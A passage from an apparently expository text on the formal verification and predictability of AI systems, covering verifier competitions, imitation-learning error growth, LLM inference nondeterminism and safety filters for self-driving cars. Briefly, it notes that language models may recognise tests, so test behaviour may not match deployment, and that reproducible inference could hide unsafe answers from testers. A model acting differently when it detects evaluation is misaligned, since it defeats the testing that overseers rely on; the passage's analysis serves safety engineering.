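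The argument is again by contradiction. If such a proof existed, a program could search through all proofs until it found one of this form, and then print the x in it. The program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only 20 bits to write down when n is a million. For large n, x would therefore have a description much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement the system proved.

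Hasan's theorem does not support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above some level of complexity. The obstacle in the theorem is the claim about complexity, which a safety engineer has no reason to prove. For example, if the policy is that the commanded speed stays below 50 km/h, a few lines of code can certify every compliant decision by reading the speed from x and comparing it with 50, however random the camera image that x also contains. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, can help only if a fixed checker can accept such proofs.

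### Which premises hold for a trained system

Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must handle any program, but engineers can choose a design whose behaviour they know how to prove. Chess programmers do this when they let the engine rank only legal moves. If a proof attempt fails, engineers can change the design or retrain the network and try again.

A fixed network also cannot run forever. An ordinary image classifier performs the same number of multiplications for every input and then stops. The number of possible inputs is finite too. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power of 8,112 such images, a number with more than 19,000 digits. The question is decidable because a program that tried them all would eventually return the right answer, but the search would take far too long to be practical. Gumbau Mezquita,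 who argues that no algorithm can certify general AI, accepts that the question is decidable for a single fixed finite system and says the difficulty there is the amount of computation required.

His stronger results concern systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safe version will produce a safe successor. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, whose weights are fixed, from learning AI, which keeps learning in use. A proof about a learned system stays valid as long as its weights stay the same, and its maker can attempt a new proof for each update. For a learning system, someone would have to prove a property of the learning procedure itself, or have a checker approve each change before the system adopts it.

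Software agents come closer to meeting the theorem's premises. The network inside a coding agent is fixed, but the programs it writes can be anything. Operators can restore a bound by allowing only a restricted programming language or by limiting time and memory.

The remaining premise of Rice's theorem is that the checker must always return yes or no. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, but it may return "unknown". The theorem does not rule out sound verifiers, and even a program that always returns "unknown" is one. A sound verifier's usefulness depends on how often it reaches a verdict about systems that people want to build. An operator who runs only certified programs will reject some safe ones but admit no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle describes a similar compromise, a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse, but may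 or may not include the programs in between.

These theorems therefore rule out a universal safety checker. An engineer may still be able to prove a particular property of a particular network, and the theorems imply nothing about how likely a particular car is to crash.

### Why checking a network is expensive

Most verification research deals with networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

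y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1 here. A verifier has to prove the specification without anyone noticing that y is |x|.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out values above 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same x and therefore can't both output 1.

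Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that fact. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and if x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0. In both cases y lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so the verifier has proved the specification.

A better bound avoids the split in this example. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the result is y ≤ 1. This technique, called linear bound propagation, keeps x in the bounds and so keeps track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same input. In a deep network, the gaps between the neurons and their lines add up from layer to layer, and the verifier usually still has to split.

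Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The program computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron, one whose input could be positive or negative, and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It then repeats the process on each case. With n undecided neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, but a good bound often proves the property for many cases at once.

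Probably no method avoids this growth on every network. Katz et al. (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether each letter can be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds, with clauses such as "A or not B or C".

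A network can encode the puzzle of finding true or false values that satisfy every clause in a list. Take the clause "a or not b or c", and let each variable be 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron per clause, the sum of their outputs is the number of failed clauses, and a few extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the sum never reaches 0 is then equivalent to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

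The annual competition for neural-network verifiers includes 100 networks of this type, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, although 100 variables allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as networks grow, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how long one particular network will take.

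### The 2026 competition

The organisers give every tool the same networks and properties, a time limit for each question, and a choice of cloud machines of equal cost. A tool may prove the property, produce an input that violates it, or return no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

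Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven in its final ranking for the year before. α,β-CROWN, from a team now based at the University of Illinois, won both times. It runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, came third.

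The best tools have become much faster. One benchmark consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that recommend turns to pilots to prevent collisions. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Splitting accounts for much of this success. A deliberately simple entry that uses linear bounds but never splits proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

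The overall share of 94% combines very different questions. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks:

| Network | Property | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice, 300 neurons | Advice meets stated rules over ranges of five flight measurements | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | Label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 18 | 0 |
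| Vision transformers, about 70,000 weights | Label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Object detector for 52 × 52 images | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Label survives changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Indoor-object classifiers | Label survives a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 |

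The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its questions and only 61.5% of theirs. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel vary, which probably leaves most neurons either always on or always off. Transformers, the type of network that language models also use, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes questions that simple bounds could settle, so the 61.5% covers only hard questions and is a poor estimate for an average image.

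These transformers are far less capable than anything a car would use. They have two or three layers, classify small pictures into ten classes, and get only about 60% of the test pictures right. No tool proved any property for the traffic signs, and for most of the questions α,β-CROWN found an altered image that changed the label.

Another tool, ACT, is listed as proving all 200 transformer questions, although it finished tenth overall. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every question for which an attack program could find a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. A tool that answered "proved" every time could get full marks without anyone being able to refute it, so ACT's result may be correct, but this benchmark can't confirm it.

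A program can have bugs even if the verification method it implements is sound. The organisers marked as incorrect ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks, 94 from the fourth-placed NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN, counting both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Rounding also causes errors, because many methods are designed for exact real numbers but computers calculate with a limited number of digits. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN claimed a proof on at least one question where another tool claimed a violation. The organisers penalised neither answer, most likely because they tolerate violations that depend on an output difference of less than 0.0001.

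Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One 2026 benchmark uses six classifiers trained in this way, four on the same ten classes of small pictures and two on a set with 200 classes. A standard-width network trained on the ten classes to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of that size would alter the network's correct answer. With training for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, 5% of the 60,000 verification questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

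### Controllers and cameras

A proof about one evaluation of a network does not cover a whole drive, because each action changes the next observation. To account for this, closed-loop verification starts from a set of possible states, bounds the network's possible actions in those states, uses a model of the vehicle to bound the states that can follow, and repeats. Each round loosens the bounds, and after enough rounds they may be too wide to prove anything. Alternatively, one can prove that a system starting in some safe set of states never leaves it.

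Two benchmarks from 2026 require proofs that hold across a whole region of states. One contains small control tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers. Three tools settled all 12 of its questions, proving six properties and finding violations of the other six. The other benchmark tests whether a trained controller keeps a simplified drone stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions, and no other tool settled more than nine. This benchmark replaces the equations of the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate that motion, so the proofs are about the imitation. To apply them to a real drone, an engineer would need a limit on the imitation's error, just as the designer of the cart needed a limit on its mass.

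Cameras make the problem harder, because no simple formula gives the image that a camera will record at a given place. Researchers often substitute a second network that generates images. In a benchmark about an aircraft taxiing along its centre line, the generator receives the aircraft's sideways offset, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The controller then steers by the generated image. With four inputs in place of thousands of pixels, nine tools settled all 60 questions. Each question was whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula, which is only a step towards a proof about taxiing. The proofs also cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not apply to puddles on the taxiway if it never learned to generate them.

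The indoor-object benchmark computes its images from dense three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes, so it does not depend on a generator. It allows camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. At that scale, covering one metre of travel along a single line would take about 50,000 adjoining proofs.

### Pixels and pedestrians

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network labels a certain photograph "pedestrian" and keeps that label when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255. If the pedestrian takes one step, the scene looks almost the same to a driver, but some pixels along the edge of her coat change from dark cloth to bright pavement. Those pixels change by perhaps 100 levels out of 255, and the proof covers changes of only one level, so it does not apply to the new image.

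The developer would like to prove that the car brakes for every image that shows a pedestrian in its path. Braking is easy to express as a condition on the output, but the condition on the input requires a definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody has one, for the same reason that nobody could define Goodloe's bluebird. Anyone who had such a definition in a form a computer could evaluate would already have a perfect pedestrian detector and would not need to train a network.

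Robustness to small input changes is also not evidence that a network's outputs are correct. A network that ignores its camera and always outputs "clear road" is perfectly robust, and a verifier can quickly prove it.

Proofs about a network are more informative about the world when its inputs are physical quantities. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so an engineer can state a rule about distant or slow aircraft and check it over the whole range. A similar benchmark from Collins Aerospace uses networks that estimate how much working life a mechanical part has left. One type of property requires the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall within given ranges, and seven tools settled all 62 questions. In a robotaxi, this favours proofs about the components between the list of detected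 objects and the brakes. Such a proof assumes that the list is correct, which requires separate evidence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

One research programme aims to close this gap by including a model of the world in the proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose that a safety guarantee have three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the cart example from the first section, Newton's law and the limits on the mass form the world model, stopping close enough to the mark is the specification, and the arithmetic is the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want such proofs for far more capable systems.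 They allow probabilistic guarantees, and they expect AI to help write the models and find the proofs.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself, and that the dangers people most want to exclude involve processes too complex to model in enough detail. Gumbau Mezquita's theorems suggest another objection, that nobody can permanently certify a general, self-modifying system. Supporters of formal verification can largely accept this second objection. They can require a proof about one system in one task and deploy only what the verifier certifies, though this gives up some generality. Dickson's objection is harder to answer, because a flawless proof from a wrong model can support a dangerous decision, as the example of the cart's forgotten cargo showed on a small scale.

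The clearest progress since 2024 has been in verifiers. Vibecheck's second place in a verifier competition supports the expectation that AI can do much of the work of building them, at least where a competition checks the results. However, when a verifier reports that a property holds, the competition does not require a proof that others could inspect. Ladner and colleagues list such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

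World models for open environments are much further off. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. But a model of a city street has to limit what a pedestrian may do next. A car at 50 km/h that brakes firmly needs about two seconds to stop, and in that time a running person covers about six metres. If the model allows for anyone on the pavement running into the road at any moment, the car has to pass them very slowly for the guarantee to hold. If it instead assumes that people on the pavement stay there, the car can drive at normal speed, but the proof does not cover a child who runs out.

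## Why observed behaviour does not settle behaviour in new conditions

Developers who cannot write a model of a city street can still record their cars driving millions of miles and forecast that the cars will keep behaving as they have so far. This forecast can fail for four reasons. Several policies may fit the record but behave differently in new conditions. Small errors may grow. Events may occur that nothing in the past indicated. Finally, the computer may return different outputs for identical inputs, which engineers can prevent if they accept slower computation. They can reduce the other three causes but generally cannot remove them.

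### Several policies, one record

The arm policy and the lights policy fitted the same recordings of school buses, but only one of them stopped for a bus with its lights washed out. An observer might predict behaviour better when the system is competent and its goal is known, since it will presumably do whatever serves that goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much better.

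Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who sees the system's inputs, decisions and outcomes, but not its inner workings. They assume that the system acts as if it had a model of the world, and that it takes the decision that scores best on average according to that model. They also assume that the model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training domain, which they call grounding. The observer wants to predict what the system will do after a change, for instance after someone fixes one variable at a single value.

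Usually many internal models fit the system's observed behaviour, and each implies a best decision in the new conditions. A system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can exclude at least one decision, because some alternative beats it under every model that fits. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can exclude every decision but one. When there are only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

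In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient either gets well or does not. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. Hidden causes divide the patients into five equally common types:

| Type | Blood pressure | Well after treatment 0 | Well after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes |
| 2 | low | no | yes |
| 3 | low | yes | no |
| 4 | high | yes | yes |
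| 5 | low | no | no |

The observer sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment, not the types. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure high and has no other effect. Which treatment will the AI choose?

Types 1 and 4 already have high blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. They make up 0.4 of all patients. Treatment 1 makes both types well, which contributes 0.4 to its success rate, and treatment 0 makes only type 4 well, which contributes 0.2. Nobody has observed the other 0.6 of patients when they have high blood pressure, so the AI's internal model may predict any recovery rate for them, from 0 to 1. The predicted success rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0.

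The predicted advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is lowest, at 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, when treatment 1 helps none of the unseen patients and treatment 0 helps them all. The predicted advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is lowest in the opposite case, at 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer can exclude a treatment only if the other does better under every possible model, which requires the other's lowest advantage to be above zero. Both lowest values are negative, so the observer can exclude neither treatment.

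Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that disagree in this way. One predicts success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, and the other predicts 40% and 80%. Both reproduce the original record exactly. A longer record of the same kind of patients would not help choose between them, because the calculation already uses the true frequencies.

The theorem still lets the observer exclude decisions when the new condition was common in the old data. For two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, the observer adds the share of patients who had the condition and got well after treatment A to the share who had it and stayed ill after treatment B. If the total is above 1, a competent AI will not choose B. In the example, the highest total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so no decision can be excluded. But suppose 90% of patients had high blood pressure, and treatment 1 had cured 80% of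 them and treatment 0 only 50%. The total would be 0.72 + 0.45 = 1.17, and treatment 1 would stay at least 17 percentage points ahead whatever the model predicts for the remaining 10%. If treatment 0 is the dangerous one, the observer gets a useful safety guarantee without looking inside the system.

Records from several domains narrow the ranges further. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no record lets the observer exclude any decision. Weaker assumptions about the AI also widen the ranges. The limits of −0.4 and −0.8 become about −0.55 and −0.88 if the internal model may misjudge the probability of any event by up to 0.1. They become −0.64 and −0.82 if the AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with a good result on the official measure at least 90% of the time. Real systems probably satisfy grounding only roughly, so the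 original figures overstate how precisely the observer can predict their decisions.

A robotaxi's developer has an advantage over this observer, because the developer can run the network on images of snowy streets before expanding to a snowy city. Such testing helps only if the system behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere, which is doubtful for language models that recognise tests. Testing also does not help with changes that nobody has thought to record.

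### Errors that grow

Knowing the policy is not enough to forecast where it will take the car, because the forecast starts from a measured position and no measurement is exact. In many systems a small deviation grows by the same factor in every second. After t seconds, an initial error e₀ has become

e₀ · e^(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. If λ is 1 per second, an error of 1 centimetre reaches 1 metre when e^t = 100, which takes 4.6 seconds. With an instrument ten times better, the error starts at 1 millimetre and reaches 1 metre after 6.9 seconds. The better instrument has bought 2.3 seconds, and each further tenfold improvement buys another 2.3. To forecast a position to within a metre half a minute ahead, an engineer would have to measure it to about a thousandth of the width of an atom.

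A stick balanced on a palm starts to fall in roughly this way, yet people can keep it upright. Suppose that λ is again 1 per second, and that a controller measures the deviation to within 1 centimetre ten times a second and cancels the measured amount. At most 1 centimetre remains after each correction, and this grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, before the next one. The deviation therefore never exceeds about 1.1 centimetres while the controller runs. As with the thermostat, the designer needs only a limit, in this case on how much an error can grow in a tenth of a second. If the controller made a correction only every five seconds, a 1-centimetre error would grow to about 1.5 metres between corrections.

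Feedback works here because every correction pushes in the right direction, but a learned policy may push in the wrong one. In imitation learning, developers record what an expert does and train a policy to do the same. A good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to come back from it. When the trained policy makes a small error and drifts, it reaches situations it has hardly been trained on. For this reason, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a driving simulator experiment, treats a low error on recordings held back from training as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive.

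*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert meets, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. The policy's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by up to εT². One factor of T comes from the number of opportunities to err, and the other from the number of later steps a single error can spoil.

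A policy that leaves its lane with probability 0.001 per step and never returns spends an average of about 4.9 steps outside the lane on a 100-step drive. On a 200-step drive, the average is about 18.8, nearly four times as high. If the policy returned after a single step each time, the averages would be about 0.1 and 0.2.

In their remedy, DAgger, the learned policy drives and the expert gives the right action for every situation the policy gets into. The developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. With enough rounds, the extra penalty is at most about uTε, which now grows linearly with the number of steps, T. The error rate ε is measured in the situations that the learned policy itself meets, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert needs three steps to return to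 the lane, u is about 3, and the extra penalty on a 100-step drive with ε = 0.001 is at most about 0.3.

However, if one wrong action sends the car off a bridge, u is as large as T and the corrections bring no improvement. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, an expert who answers questions helps the learner no more than one who only demonstrates.

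Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), at Volkswagen's software company and the Technical University of Berlin, tried such training on a driving model called SimLingo in *RoG-DAgger*. They found that collisions accounted for about 80% of the model's failed routes on one simulator benchmark, while its training data contained few near-collisions. Training on corrections doubled its score on a benchmark of long routes from 22 to 44 and raised its success rate in unfamiliar scenarios from 55% to 66%. The model still fails about a third of those scenarios, so its own errors explain only some of its failures.

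The group also came across the problem with u. In about 30% of cases, following the expert program's advice just before a collision would still have led to a collision, mainly because the program braked but did not swerve. The researchers therefore let the expert also consider swerving, and made it take over before the collision became unavoidable.

Theorists disagree about how far the εT² result applies to current methods, and this seems to depend on the kind of action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can do much better than the older theory suggested. With a suitable training objective, the same policy at every step, and an expert the policy can copy exactly, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to T. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning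 when Actions are Continuous*, show that when simple, smooth policies choose continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves.

These results are compatible because a program choosing a chess move can match the expert exactly almost every time, whereas one choosing a steering angle is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that in unstable systems, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. But plain imitation works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert steadies the system. This gives developers a reason to record drivers recovering from mistakes as well as driving well.

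*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measures error growth directly in twelve simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap. Goyal changed one action slightly, by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, and then either let the robot carry out its remaining planned actions blind or let the policy plan again at every step. In most situations the results were unclear. Where the results of the blind runs were clear, errors grew more often than they shrank, and planning again rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. In three of the tasks, the median growth rates were 0.009, 0.015 and 0.017 per step, equivalent to errors growing by roughly a quarter to a half over 24 steps. Growth was usually fastest at the start, so the constant λ in the formula is a simplification, and a rate measured over a short time overstates later growth.

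This is one researcher's preprint and covers only simulated robots, but it fits the puzzling observation that robots often do better when they carry out several planned actions before planning again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that, for smooth systems without randomness, doing so can greatly reduce compounding error, and that a policy acting on old observations gets exactly the same reduction. Fresh observations can evidently make a policy perform worse when it has not learned how to respond to them.

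### New information from outside

Suppose now that the policy is perfect and corrects quickly. Gusts of wind still push the car sideways. Let d(t) be the push at step t, and suppose that nine tenths of each push carries over to the next step while something new is added:

d(t) = 0.9·d(t−1) + w(t).

The new part w(t) has mean zero and variance 1 and is independent of everything before it. Without correction, the variance V of the push satisfies V = 0.81·V + 1, so V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26.

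A controller adds a correction z(t), which leaves the error e(t) = d(t) + z(t). Any real controller needs some time to measure and act, so z(t) can depend only on errors up to step t−1. Control theorists call such a loop strictly causal. Each earlier error was an earlier push plus an earlier correction, and that correction depended on pushes that came earlier still. If one follows this back to the start, z(t) turns out to depend only on past pushes and the starting state. The error is therefore

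e(t) = [0.9·d(t−1) + z(t)] + w(t),

and everything inside the brackets is settled before w(t) arrives. Because w(t) is independent of the bracket and averages zero, the average of e(t)² equals the average of the squared bracket plus 1. The best the controller can do is to make the bracket zero by choosing z(t) = −0.9·d(t−1). It can work out d(t−1) by subtracting its own last correction from the last error. This removes 81% of the variance and leaves 1, and no training method can produce a controller that leaves less.

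Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, prove a general version of this limit. It holds for disturbances with any distribution and for every strictly causal feedback loop, including one whose controller is a neural network. Their formula uses entropy instead of variance. Entropy here measures how uncertain the current disturbance remains once all the earlier ones are known. For the gusts, if w is normally distributed, the formula again gives 1. Fang and Zhu point out that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, but that the limit applies to every such function.

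They also give a limit for the largest error instead of the typical one. If w is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, no controller can guarantee errors smaller than 1. If w is normally distributed, gusts of any size are possible, so no controller can guarantee any maximum. To guarantee a maximum deviation for the car, a designer therefore needs a firm bound on the new part of the disturbance, like the 1-newton limit on the draught that pushed the cart.

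Delay makes control worse. If the correction at step t can use only pushes up to step t−10, even the best controller leaves a variance of 4.62 out of 5.26, which is little improvement. A faster loop helps, and so does earlier information. A car that tracks a cyclist's position and also detects a glance over the shoulder can predict a swerve better than one that tracks position alone. Another vehicle can signal by radio that it is about to brake. The limit then applies to whatever remains uncertain given the extra signal. Some uncertainty always remains, because people change their minds faster than a car can respond.

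An error that no controller can remove is not necessarily dangerous. If one unit in the example is 5 centimetres, the best controller leaves a typical deviation of 5 centimetres, which is harmless in a lane with half a metre to spare on each side.

### Same input, different output

A fixed network can return different outputs for the same input if the computer adds numbers in a different order, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives binary examples of the same effect in the number formats language models use. Longer formats reduce the rounding error but do not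 eliminate it.

Such differences usually affect only the last digits, but a language model can magnify them. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the two resulting texts may have little in common a page later. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that zero temperature, fixed random seeds and processing one request at a time still do not guarantee identical outputs.

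In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order of addition changes from one run to the next mainly because the load on the server varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The usual explanation had been that thousands of processor cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. A user who sends the same question twice may therefore get two different answers because other people were sending more requests the second time.

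Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and used them to run Qwen3-8B, a small open model, deterministically. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work within weeks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

This solves the problem on one kind of hardware with one version of the software, but *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services often mix several kinds of graphics processor and several software versions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses the harder problem of getting identical results on different processors. An earlier method used a longer number format, which slowed the model and still left the order of addition to the manufacturer's software.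 The newer method sets the complete order of addition from the shape of the calculation alone. This source of variation therefore has known engineering solutions, and the remaining question is how much speed operators will give up to use them.

Reproducible outputs let engineers replay an incident exactly and, after an update, tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise. But a reproducible system is not necessarily predictable. A system is reproducible if running it again on the same input gives the same result. It is predictable to the extent that someone can say beforehand what it will do, including on inputs that nobody has tried. A chess engine with fixed settings can replay, move for move, a game that its programmers could not have foreseen. Conversely, nobody can reproduce a particular throw of a fair die, but anyone can predict that about a sixth of a large number of throws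 will be sixes.

Exact arithmetic does little to make a robotaxi's behaviour on the road more predictable, because its cameras never record precisely the same image twice. In language models, fixing the arithmetic may even hide unsafe answers from testers. Suppose a model's most probable answer to a prompt is safe and a nearly as probable one is not. On a fully reproducible server at zero temperature, a tester can send that prompt a hundred times and see the safe answer every time, while a user who words the request slightly differently may get the unsafe one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference outright, which goes too far for anyone who has to reproduce a system's behaviour to investigate an accident.

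## Keeping actions inside a safe set

A list of legal moves is enough to bound a chess program's actions, but a self-driving car needs a stronger check, because an action that is harmless now can make a crash two seconds later unavoidable. The check must establish whether the car could still avoid a crash after the proposed action. This requires equations for the car's motion, but no knowledge of how the policy chose the action.

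### A braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d and can brake at up to b metres per second squared. A state is acceptable if the car has not hit the obstacle, so d ≥ 0. But in some acceptable states, the car can no longer stop in time. If b is 6, for example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) cannot stop before an obstacle 10 metres away.

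*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of states as control invariant if, from every state in it, some available control keeps the system in the set at all later times. A safe set is a control invariant set that contains only acceptable states.

Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so the distance to spare is

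h = d − v²/(2b).

The safe set consists of all states with h ≥ 0, where h is the distance to the obstacle minus the car's stopping distance. At 15 m/s, with a braking deceleration of b = 6 m/s², the car needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, h is 11.25 metres, so the state is in the safe set.

To stop h from falling below zero, the designer limits how fast it may fall. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Therefore

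dh/dt = −v − vu/b.

The control barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. This lets h fall quickly while it is large and not at all once it reaches zero. Solving for u gives the permitted acceleration:

u ≤ −b(1 − αh/v).

At the boundary, where h = 0, this becomes u ≤ −b, so the car must brake fully and comes to rest just at the obstacle. Elsewhere in the safe set the limit is above −b, so working brakes can always meet it. Engineers call a function with this property a control barrier function. Vertovec and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem that, for such a function, the states with h ≥ 0 form a control invariant set.

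The choice of α changes how the car drives but not the safe set. At 15 m/s and 30 metres, α = 1 per second limits acceleration to at most −1.5 m/s², so the car must already brake gently. With α = 2 per second the limit is +3 m/s², so the car may still speed up but will have to brake harder later.

Real cars also take time to start braking. A delay of 0.5 seconds at 15 m/s adds 7.5 metres to the stopping distance, for a total of 26.25 metres. On a wet road with b = 3, braking takes 37.5 metres and the total is 45 metres. A filter built for the dry road would therefore permit unsafe states on the wet one. If it triggers full braking at 26.25 metres, the car has 18.75 metres left when the brakes engage, and it hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h.

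### Three designs

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes safety filters as having three parts: a monitor that measures the risk, a fallback that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes effect. To compare the common designs, suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s on a dry road with no delay, and its policy keeps outputting an acceleration of 1 m/s².

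**The Simplex architecture** combines a learned controller, a simpler backup controller and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It runs through these steps in every control cycle:

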